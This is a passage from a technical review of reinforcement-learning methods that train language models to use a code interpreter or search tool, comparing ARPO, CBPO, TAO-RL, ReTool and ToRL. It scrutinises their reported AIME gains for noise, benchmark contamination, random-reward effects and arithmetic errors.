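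Turn-level credit is difficult to assign because the chances of success are unknown. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) gives each turn its own reward, attached to the turn's last token. MT-GRPO, as *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) explains, combines feedback on a turn with a share of the final outcome. In TARL, a method in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a language model judges every turn. *VETTA* (2026) trains a small value model to predict success for both whole turns and single tokens.

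Branching needs only the final answers. The software returns to a point in an attempt, has the model continue from there several times, and counts the successes. This requires extra generation, and a few continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success from that point. If the true chance is 50%, four continuations will all have the same result one time in eight.

### Branching where uncertainty rises

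Dong and colleagues' method, ARPO, branches after tool results. In the best configuration they tested, the model first makes 8 complete attempts at a problem and leaves room for 8 more. After each tool result, the software lets it write a few tokens and measures how far entropy has risen above its level at the start of the attempt. It then computes

$$P=\alpha+\beta\,\Delta H,$$

where $\Delta H$ is the normalized rise, $\alpha$ is a base value and $\beta$ sets the weight of uncertainty. If $P$ exceeds a threshold, the model writes several alternative continuations from that point. Any room left at the end goes to new complete attempts.

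Text before a branch belongs to more than one attempt, so it receives the average of their advantages. If one continuation succeeds with an advantage of +1.73 and the other fails with −0.58, the shared text gets +0.58. Each continuation keeps its own advantage. Dong and colleagues get this average from the ordinary GRPO objective, which includes the shared text once for each attempt. This gave higher and steadier rewards than assigning the average explicitly.

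A branch does not repeat the tool calls that came before it. With Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO needed about half as many tool calls during training as GRPO. ARPO also had higher average accuracy than GRPO over ten mathematics and knowledge tasks, by 2.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B, 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, about nine tenths of the gain on the five mathematics tests comes from three more correct answers on AIME.

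All these runs began with a cold start on about 54,000 examples, partly to avoid early collapse. They are evidence that branching helps a stable run learn more, but they do not test whether it would stabilize an unstable one.

### Branching anywhere in the attempt

The decisive step may not come right after a tool result. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in which the model listed six ways of placing parentheses in an expression and had Python evaluate them. The program ran correctly but found two values instead of four because the list was incomplete, so branching after the tool result would have been too late. In another attempt, Python returned the same error twice, but the model still answered correctly because it had already solved the problem by algebra.

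The CBPO method checks for uncertain points every 64 tokens throughout the response. The model makes 6 complete attempts and up to 10 branches. Each new branch lowers the priority of its attempt and its position, which keeps the branches from clustering.

A point where the model is uncertain may not be important, because the model may only be choosing between two phrasings. CBPO therefore also measures how much the results differ among continuations from the same point, using the standard deviation of their rewards. This standard deviation is 0.5 if two of four continuations succeed and 0 if all four do. CBPO strengthens the advantages after points where the results vary more than usual and weakens them elsewhere, by at most 10% in either direction.

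Wang and colleagues gave every reinforcement learning method the same supervised starting model, data, tools, number of updates and 16 attempts per problem. GIGPO and Tree-GRPO, two of the rivals, also compare attempts that share a history. These are the averages over five mathematics tests and five search tests:

| Method | Mathematics, 1.7 billion | Search, 1.7 billion | Mathematics, 4 billion | Search, 4 billion |
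| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 62.1 | 45.7 | 65.6 | 49.6 |
| GIGPO | 63.1 | 50.2 | 66.5 | 54.3 |
| Tree-GRPO | 63.8 | 50.8 | 66.7 | 55.0 |
| ARPO | 64.3 | 51.4 | 67.1 | 55.7 |
| CBPO | 66.0 | 53.2 | 69.3 | 57.5 |

With the larger model, ARPO beats GRPO by 1.5 points in mathematics and 6.1 in search. Assigning credit locally seems to matter more for search, which fits Dong and colleagues' finding that search results make the model more uncertain than Python output does. However, the search scores mostly measure word overlap with the reference answer, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

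Without the adjustment for varying results, CBPO's mathematics average fell by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger, a surprisingly large effect for a change of at most 10% in the advantages. In both cases, about nine tenths of the drop comes from four AIME problems, so confirming it would require repeated training runs. Wang and colleagues did not test a version of CBPO that branches only after tool results, and they acknowledge that the benefit of searching the whole response is still unmeasured.

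### Combining a filter with an entropy bonus

TAO-RL, the method in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), combines filtering with attention to uncertain tokens. It discards a wrong attempt only if none of its tool calls succeeded. It also drops groups in which every attempt has the same result.

TAO-RL then picks out the most uncertain 20% of the tokens that follow tool results and changes their advantages to

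$$\tilde{A}=\hat{A}\,(1+a\,z),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the token's entropy exceeds the average, and $a$ is 0.01. A token three standard deviations above the average goes from +1.73 to +1.78. With $a$ at 0.1, accuracy fell substantially.

Cao and colleagues retrained the rival methods on Qwen2.5-7B with the same settings. AEPO is a successor to ARPO that limits branching at several uncertain steps in a row:

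| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain multi-turn training | 10.6% | 10.4% | 42.1% |
| AEPO | 16.7% | 10.2% | 57.2% |
| SimpleTIR | 33.3% | 21.0% | 77.5% |
| TAO-RL | 35.4% | 24.0% | 78.8% |

Only 54% of the model's programs ran after plain training, compared with 99% after training with either SimpleTIR or TAO-RL. AEPO, which branches at uncertain points, made more tool calls than TAO-RL, but its accuracy declined late in training and its gradient norm fluctuated strongly. Branching was therefore not enough to keep this run stable.

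SimpleTIR's 33.3% is far below the 50.5% that Xue and colleagues reported for the same base model. The two teams used different training problems, and other settings may differ too. The gap between the two results is much larger than TAO-RL's lead over SimpleTIR, so comparing scores from separate papers is not a reliable way to judge which method is better.

TAO-RL's filter accounts for most of its improvement, raising AIME 2024 accuracy from 10.6% to 29.2% on its own. A version with the entropy bonus reached 35.8%, slightly above the full method, but it also removed attempts with faulty code formatting, so the bonus may not explain the higher score. TAO-RL's small lead over SimpleTIR may come partly from finishing more often, since it gave a properly boxed answer in 58.8% of its AIME 2024 attempts, compared with 51.7% for SimpleTIR.

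### Which methods have had a fair comparison

| Method | Rivals tested under equal conditions | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleTIR | plain training, AEPO, TAO-RL | Cao and colleagues |
| TAO-RL | plain training, AEPO, SimpleTIR | Cao and colleagues |
| ARPO | GRPO and DAPO | Dong and colleagues |
| ARPO | GRPO, DAPO, GIGPO, Tree-GRPO, CBPO | Wang and colleagues |
| CBPO | GRPO, DAPO, GIGPO, Tree-GRPO, ARPO | Wang and colleagues |
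| Resample on Correct | none; only plain GRPO with half as many attempts | Shang and colleagues |

In both comparisons of competing remedies, the team's own new method performed best. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives, so leads of two or three points are weak evidence. None of these experiments compares SimpleTIR or TAO-RL with ARPO or CBPO. The AEPO run comes closest, but it used a base model, while Wang and colleagues began with supervised training.

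The evidence for filtering is stronger, because two teams found large gains over plain multi-turn training. For a base model with an interpreter, discarding attempts with void turns is a simple first safeguard. Branching takes more work to implement and looks most worthwhile for search. To filter search attempts, a trainer would have to redefine a void turn as one with neither a query nor an answer, and Xue and colleagues caution that their rule may not carry over directly to other tasks.

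## Measuring the gain in mathematics

ReTool and ToRL both score far higher on AIME than earlier versions of the same Qwen models. Part of the gain could come from luck, since the test has only 30 problems, or from the starting model having already seen the problems, rather than from the interpreter and the training.

### Separating the tool from the training

Feng and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

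| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Cold start with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on text alone | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Cold start with code, then reinforcement learning with the interpreter (ReTool) | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The text-only run also began with a cold start on plain-text solutions, so it differs from ReTool mainly in lacking the interpreter. By this comparison, the interpreter adds 27.0 points on AIME 2024 and 12.6 on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning adds 26.1 and 14.8 points on the same tests to the model that had only imitated demonstrations with code. These gains overlap, so adding them would count part of the improvement twice.

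The AIME 2024 and 2025 results together give no clear sign that combining code with reinforcement learning gains more than the sum of their separate gains. On AIME 2024, the cold start with code gained 14.2 points over the untrained model and text-only reinforcement learning gained 13.3, for a total of 27.5. ReTool, which combines the two, gained 40.3, which suggests that they strengthen each other. On AIME 2025, however, the separate gains add up to 47.4 points, and ReTool gained only 37.4.

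ReTool needed 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the text-only run. But steps with an interpreter take longer, about twice as long in ToRL's setup. At that ratio, 400 steps with the interpreter would take as long as 800 without it, so the saving in time would be much smaller than the saving in steps.

The comparison does not include an untrained model that has the interpreter. For smaller models, *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* helps to fill this gap with an independent test of ToRL and its main rival, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. OlymMATH is a harder set of Olympiad-level problems:

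| Model | Interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlymMATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | no | 8.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | yes | 25.8% | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| ToRL-7B | yes | 37.9% | 29.2% | 28.5% |

Switching on the Python interpreter raised the AIME 2024 score of Alibaba's model by 17.7 points without any further training, and ToRL scored another 12.1 points higher. Alibaba had already trained its model to use Python, so the 12.1 points are ToRL's advantage over an older training recipe, not over a model new to tools. When Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without the interpreter, the resulting model scored about 14 points below ToRL on AIME 2024.

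An interpreter does not help every model. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models lost 24% accuracy on average on simple AIME problems when they had tools. It also reports gains on simple problems for ReTool-7B and ZeroTIR-7B, but these are based on one and four problems, respectively, so they are very weak evidence.

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* also compared the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model with a version trained by tool-based reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Both did much better with the interpreter than in text alone. With many attempts, the base model with the interpreter overtook the trained one. Training therefore seems mainly to make success more likely on each attempt, rather than to enable the model to solve new problems.

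The benefit also depends on the type of problem. The interpreter helped a great deal in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very little in geometry, where the hard part is often setting up the problem correctly. The same training could therefore look less effective in a year when the test has more geometry problems.

### An error in ToRL's average

Li and colleagues tested ToRL-7B on five sets of problems and printed an average of 62.1%, which is 14.7 points above Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the interpreter. The five scores do not give that average:

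| Test | Qwen with interpreter | ToRL-7B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 43.3% | 16.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 13.3 |
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 82.2% | 3.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.0% | 49.9% | 4.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| Average, recalculated | 47.4% | 56.1% | 8.6 |
| Average, as printed | 47.4% | 62.1% | 14.7 |

ToRL's lead is therefore 8.6 points. The error favors ToRL but looks accidental, because another error in the same table works against it. The smaller Qwen model with the interpreter averages 39.3%, but the table lists 41.3%, which reduces the 1.5-billion-parameter ToRL model's lead from 9.2 points to 7.2.

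The corrected average still gives a lot of weight to a few problems. ToRL answered nine more AIME problems correctly than Qwen over the two years, and these account for 6.0 of the 8.6 points. MATH500 has 500 problems, but it counts no more towards the average than one year of AIME.

### What 30 problems can show

A score of 43.3% on AIME 2024 means 13 problems solved out of 30. If the 30 problems are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is

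$$\sqrt{\frac{0.433\times 0.567}{30}}\approx 0.09,$$

or 9 percentage points. The usual 95% range runs from about 26% to 61%.

Comparing two models on the same problems is more informative, because both face the same easy and hard ones. On AIME 2024, ToRL solved 13 problems and Qwen with the interpreter solved 8. The most favourable case for ToRL is that it solved the same 8 and five others. If the models were equally good, each of those five would be a coin toss, and five tosses all land on the same side one time in 16. Even in this case, one year of AIME is weak evidence. The lead on AIME 2025 and the independent test make the evidence much more convincing.

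ToRL's scores rest on one attempt per problem, in which the model always chose the most probable token. ReTool's scores average 32 sampled attempts, which removes most of the luck in sampling but leaves the luck in which problems appeared on the test. If $p_i$ is the chance that the model solves problem $i$, the squared standard error for $n$ problems with $k$ attempts each is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right).$$

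Only the second term shrinks as $k$ grows. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives enough data to estimate both terms for one model. It repeated an eight-attempt test on AIME 2024 sixteen times and got an average of 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between repeats. The formula then gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Attempts per problem | From sampling | From the choice of problems | Combined |
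| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 1 to 8 makes the result considerably more reliable, but increasing it further to 32 hardly helps. After that, only adding more problems improves reliability.

The text-only scores in ReTool's comparison may be noisier than ReTool's own score. ReTool's 66.98% is an average over 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, or 643 correct answers out of 960. The text-only scores are 40.00% and 36.67%, which are exactly 12 and 11 problems out of 30. Two averages over 32 attempts would be unlikely to both equal a whole number of problems, so the text-only scores may come from a single attempt per problem.

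Evaluation settings also affect scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine text-only models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, since independent sampling on 30 problems cannot give a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

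One study recommends averaging scores over at least ten runs. When published models were retested this way, reinforcement learning on top of a small distilled DeepSeek model brought little or no significant gain. Models trained from the Qwen2.5-Math base gained more, but often still did worse than Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions. The retests did not cover training with an interpreter, but they are a good reason to distrust small leads in reported scores.

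### Had the models already seen the problems?

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on a huge amount of web text, which may have included older competition problems and their solutions. If it did, the model could score well on those problems by reproducing memorized answers instead of solving them.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this by giving models only the beginning of each problem. In one case Qwen2.5-7B received "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and continued, word for word, with the rest of the question, which asks when 2 to the power 24 is a perfect nth power. It then gave the correct answer, 7. The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%:

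| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless the model had seen the problems. The evidence for AIME 2024 is weaker but still clear, since the model completed six of the 30 problems exactly.

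ToRL starts from the model with the highest rates in Wu and colleagues' tests, and ReTool starts from a larger related model that they did not test. The two papers' absolute scores on MATH500 and AIME 2024 are therefore suspect.

Comparisons between runs with and without an interpreter are more reliable than the absolute scores. Both runs start with the same memorized answers, so memorization alone does not explain why the run with the interpreter does better. It could still distort the comparison if one kind of training brings out more of those answers.

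AIME 2025 is a better test than AIME 2024 because its problems are newer than Qwen2.5. ReTool gained 37.4 points over the untrained model on AIME 2025, almost as much as the 40.3 it gained on AIME 2024. In the independent test, ToRL led Qwen with the interpreter by 10.4 points on AIME 2025 and 12.1 on AIME 2024. Contamination therefore does not explain most of the improvement. However, ReTool's lead over text-only training fell from 27.0 points on AIME 2024 to 12.6 on AIME 2025. With 30 problems a year, this drop could be chance, but 12.6 points is the safer estimate of the interpreter's value.

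### Improvement from random rewards

A second objection is that Qwen2.5-Math improves under almost any training. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, without an interpreter, and replaced the usual reward with others that contain less and less information. The random reward ignored the answer and gave each attempt 1 or 0 with equal probability. These are the gains on MATH500, where the model started at 49.4%:

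| Reward | Gain on MATH500 |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Training with random rewards raised AIME 2024 scores by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 points for correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse when the reward was unrelated to correctness.

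Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it had no interpreter and had to predict the output itself. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, predicted the output correctly to the last digit (10.816653826391969), and gave the right answer, 3√13. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

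Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for giving a boxed answer stopped helping when the answer also had to contain no Python. Rewarding correct answers still helped under that restriction, so it teaches the model something beyond the habit of writing Python.

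Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of the clipping in GRPO. On average, these rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, but clipping blocks further pushes in the same direction once the probability has changed by 20%. A token with probability 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.6 and 0.4, so the effects roughly balance. A token with probability 0.85 can reach its lower limit, 0.68, where only upward pushes count, but it can't reach its upper limit, 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely therefore become more likely.

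Shao and colleagues checked this by removing the clipping in three ways. Without it, random rewards did not reliably improve performance, though performance rose or fell by chance in some runs.

Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument but think clipping mainly brings out remembered answers. They trained the same model on freshly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, which eventually exceeded the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable results and no lasting gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

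The arithmetic experiment does not settle the matter. Writing code without running it may be less useful for long expressions with many decimal places than for competition problems, in which case the habit explanation would predict the same result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination because its training problems do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still remember the test problems.

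The effect may not be limited to Qwen either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction alone seems to bring out useful behaviour, which random updates can then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, lists three competing explanations (the code habit, contamination and the strength of the starting model) and considers the question open.

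Part of the apparent gain may also be an artefact of how researchers measured the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model was worse than the correctly tested original. Wu and colleagues found that one cause is the official chat format, which greatly lowers the scores of Qwen base models, so the measured gain from training includes the effect of learning a format.

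### How far the second objection reaches

ToRL trains Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO. The model already wrote code in 40% of its answers at the start of training, so reinforcement learning may have done little more than encourage this habit, while the interpreter replaced the model's guesses at the code's output with the real output. ToRL's results may therefore overstate how much the method would improve a model without the habit.

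The objection does not explain the whole gain, though. On AIME 2025, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, while ToRL led Qwen with the interpreter by 10.4 points. ToRL's run without the interpreter used the same starting model and correct rewards, so it should have benefited from the habit too.

ZeroTIR gives another reason for doubt, because it starts from the general Qwen2.5-7B base model. Shao and colleagues found that this model writes code in 92% of its answers but scores lower when it does, at 39.9% with code and 61.5% without. A reward that only encouraged the model to write code should therefore lower its scores. Yet with a working interpreter, ZeroTIR solved half of the AIME 2024 problems. Writing code seems to help this model when the code is actually run.

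There is less evidence from other model families. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, the May 2026 recipe, includes one run with GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools. With the interpreter available both before and after training, its score rose from 84.2% to 89.6% on HMMT 2025 and from 76.0% to 81.0% on BeyondAIME. The run shows that the whole procedure works on a model outside the Qwen family, but not how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning.

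### Scores in 2026

ReTool's 67.0% on AIME 2024 was impressive for an open model in spring 2025, but small models now reach that level by reasoning in text alone. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think three times, with eight attempts per problem, and got between 67.9% and 71.7%. The model scored about the same on AIME 2026 (70.0% to 72.1%), so there is no sign that familiarity with the older problems inflates its score.

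With an interpreter, rStar2-Agent reached 80.6% on AIME 2024, and the May 2026 recipe brought a 30-billion-parameter model to 99.2% on AIME 2025. The second score amounts to two wrong answers in 240, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. The same model scored only 16.7% on APEX 2025, a collection of national and international Olympiad problems. The original model, without tools, scored 0% on it.

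Newer models may also have seen AIME 2025 problems in training, although the test was clean for Qwen2.5. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Claude Sonnet at low effort answered two of the problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, far too few to work them out. The problems in the same positions on AIME 2026 took 755 and 1,627 tokens.

### Judging a new claim

Recalculating the averages and converting each percentage on a small test into a number of problems take only a few minutes. The conversion often makes a large lead look modest. Comparing the starting model's score with its developer's official figure is also useful.

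The remaining questions concern the experiments themselves. Here they are with the answers for ReTool and ToRL:

| Question | ReTool | ToRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a similar training run without the tool? | yes | yes |
| Is there a score for the untrained model with the tool? | no | only for a Qwen model already trained to use it |
| How many attempts per problem? | 32 | 1 |
| Is any test newer than the starting model? | AIME 2025 | AIME 2025 |
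| Did the method work on another model family? | not tested | not tested |
| Is there a run with random rewards? | no | no |

ReTool's second starting model is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it does not add another model family. After ReTool training, it scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and 54.3% on AIME 2025, but Feng and colleagues list no score for it before that training, so these figures cannot show whether it improved.

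The version of *Spurious Rewards* published at ICML 2026 recommends random-reward runs as a standard control. Such a run takes about as much compute as the real one, so a team with limited compute could do it on its smallest model. In tool-use experiments, the random-reward model should also have the interpreter, because otherwise the comparison would again mix the effect of the training with that of the tool.

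## What the trained models learn to do

An AIME score counts correct answers but does not record how the model reached them. ReTool and ToRL therefore also tracked how much code the model wrote during training, where in the answer the code appeared, and how often it ran.

### How the use of code changes

Feng and colleagues tested saved copies of ReTool from different points in reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 and 2025:

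| Measure | Change during reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- |
| Average length of an answer | from about 10,000 to 6,000 tokens |
| Share of answers with code | up to nearly 98% |
| Lines of code | almost five times as many |
| Start of the code within the answer | somewhat earlier |
| Last program runs, in correct answers | close to 100% throughout |
| Last program runs, in wrong answers | falls |

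Answers shortened quickly at first and later grew a little. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to short programs replacing long written calculations, and the later growth to more varied and complex code. Rising accuracy may also have contributed to the drop. If wrong attempts tend to be longer than correct ones, the average length falls as the model solves more problems, even if it works the same way as before. Reporting lengths separately for correct and wrong answers would show how much this matters.

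The starting position of the code divided by the length of the answer stayed between roughly 0.52 and 0.62, so the code still starts just past the middle. But because the answers are shorter, the model starts writing code well over a thousand tokens sooner.

As the share of ToRL's answers that included code doubled to 80%, more of the programs ran without errors. Li and colleagues also report that the interpreter executed a larger share of the programs, and that a larger share came before the final answer. They conclude that the model learned to recognize and avoid ineffective code. But ToRL ignores programs beyond its cap, so the share executed may have risen just because the model stopped writing extra ones.

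Writing more code after training is weak evidence that a model has become more skilled, because ToRL's starting model also wrote more code when Shao and colleagues trained it with random rewards.

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) found that calling code earlier does not necessarily improve accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter, then trained other versions with a larger advantage for correct attempts that used code early. (Adding a bonus to the reward instead made training collapse.) With the larger advantage, the first call moved from about token 4,000 to token 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard AIME 2025 problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. But accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same, so ReTool's earlier and more frequent use of code may not have caused its gain in accuracy.

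### Many more snippets, about as helpful

Feng and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet whether each piece of code in the AIME 2024 answers contributed meaningfully to solving the problem:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snippets | 471 | 5,010 |
| Helpful | 406 (86.2%) | 4,468 (89.2%) |
| Unhelpful | 65 (13.8%) | 542 (10.8%) |

If both counts cover the usual 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, the model went from writing about one snippet for every two attempts to writing five per attempt. The share of helpful snippets rose by only three percentage points. That increase would be statistically borderline even if the snippets were independent, and snippets from the same attempt are not.

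Training therefore greatly increased the amount of code without making it noticeably less relevant. The judge's verdicts do not show how much of the code was necessary, because a snippet can be relevant even if it only confirms a result the model already had. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of inefficiency in tool use, found that models often use tools to check their own reasoning rather than to solve the problem.

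Claude also labelled the purpose of each snippet. Calculation and verification were the most common purposes both before and after training, but Feng and colleagues report more variety afterwards and take this as a sign that the model selects tools more adaptively. However, they counted only purposes that appeared more than once. A purpose that accounts for one snippet in 500 would appear, on average, about once among 471 snippets and ten times among 5,010, so the larger sample would show more variety even if the mix of purposes had not changed.

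### Repairing failed programs

ReTool's main example of self-correction is the coin problem, where the model received an error message and then added the missing definition of "greedy". The new program ran and showed, for example, that always taking the largest coin that fits uses nine coins to make 42 cents, although six are enough. The model then gave the correct answer, 610.

Feng and colleagues call the model's code repair an "aha moment" because the training data had no explicit examples of repairing code. But the demonstrations kept the failed attempts from the original text solutions, so the model had probably seen many mistakes noticed and corrected in text. Reinforcement learning may have extended this habit to code. This repair was also easy, because the error message named the missing function.

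The researchers estimated how often such repairs happened by searching for words like "oops", "wait" or "correcting" between a failed program and the next one. The frequency peaked early in training, then fell and levelled off. They suggest that the model needed fewer corrections as its code improved.

This measure is weak because it misses repairs the model makes without comment and counts a "wait" even if the next program fails too. It also mixes up how often programs fail with how often the model recovers. It would be better to measure how often the model follows a failed program with a working one, and how often those attempts end in a correct answer.

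Words like these are also common in strong models generally. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found "wait", "let" and "check" more often in the strongest model they studied. Stronger models also more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. All the models, whatever their accuracy, divided problems into smaller steps.

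Researchers tested whether these behaviours help by adding them to the data for a training procedure based on ReTool's. Accuracy improved in two of three models, with a gain of 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B did worse than with ordinary training and also used the cue words less often. The behaviours seem useful for some models, but these results don't show that counting cue words is a reliable way to measure repair.

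### What an interpreter puts within reach

Training might create new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. Telling these apart requires first knowing what the interpreter contributes by itself. Lin and Xu argue that it lets a model find solutions it could practically never reach in text alone.

Lin and Xu start from the known limit that reinforcement learning never reinforces a solution with zero probability. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so they set a threshold $\varepsilon$ and count a solution as reachable only if its probability is at least $\varepsilon$.

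Suppose that a solution needs the output of a random function, which assigns each input an arbitrary string of $m$ bits. With a tool that computes the function, the model can simply look up the string. In text alone, it has to guess, and the guess is right with probability $2^{-m}$. For an otherwise identical solution $y$, the two probabilities are related by

$$q_{\text{text}}(y)=2^{-m}\,p_{\text{tool}}(y).$$

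For 256 bits, the factor is about $10^{-77}$, which is far too small for any realistic number of attempts to overcome. The model with the tool can still solve problems in text, so adding the tool doesn't reduce what it can solve.

The second argument applies to competition problems, which do not involve random functions. A model could in principle carry out an ordinary algorithm in text, but this takes too much space. A loop that checks ten million numbers needs a few dozen tokens of Python. Writing out the checks at ten tokens each would take 100 million tokens, and Lin and Xu's experiments limited answers to 16,384. Under any such limit, some calculations are too long to write out but can still be done by a program that fits.

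This is a convincing argument for the value of an interpreter, although real programs also have to finish within the sandbox's time limit. It doesn't show that training creates ability, because both parts of the argument compare the same model with and without the tool. Reinforcement learning is still limited when the model has an interpreter, because training can only reinforce programs that the model sometimes writes.

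### What the pass@k results compare

Lin and Xu tested their argument with pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem solved once in 64 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6%, a pass@8 of 12.5% and a pass@64 of 100%. Pass@$k$ therefore measures how reliably the model solves a problem when $k$ is small, and whether it can solve the problem at all when $k$ is large.

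They compared Qwen3-8B in text alone with a version trained by reinforcement learning to use the interpreter. Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 very hard problems with answers that software can check:

| Attempts | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2024, tool | AIME 2025, text | AIME 2025, tool | Omni-MATH-512, text | Omni-MATH-512, tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 51.8% | 68.4% | 35.9% | 51.3% |
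| 16 | 83.1% | 90.2% | 76.1% | 91.2% | 55.7% | 72.3% |
| 256 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The AIME gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems. Lucky guesses also matter with this many attempts, because 256 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer about 23% of the time. The larger set is better evidence. Of its 512 problems, the model with the tool solved 79 (15.4%) that the text model never solved, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text model did solve.

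*(Both percentages are shares of the whole set.)*

However, the two models differ in tool and training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model, but their pass@k comparison uses the original Qwen3-8B and doesn't test it with an interpreter. The gap therefore reflects the combined effect of tool and training, and the length limit may widen it. Luo and colleagues report 76.0% for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 with text-only reasoning, well above the 63.3% here.

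Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suits a standard algorithm. Even on the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with the tool led by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts. They conclude that the interpreter helps with abstract problems too, but here too, training alone could explain some of the lead.

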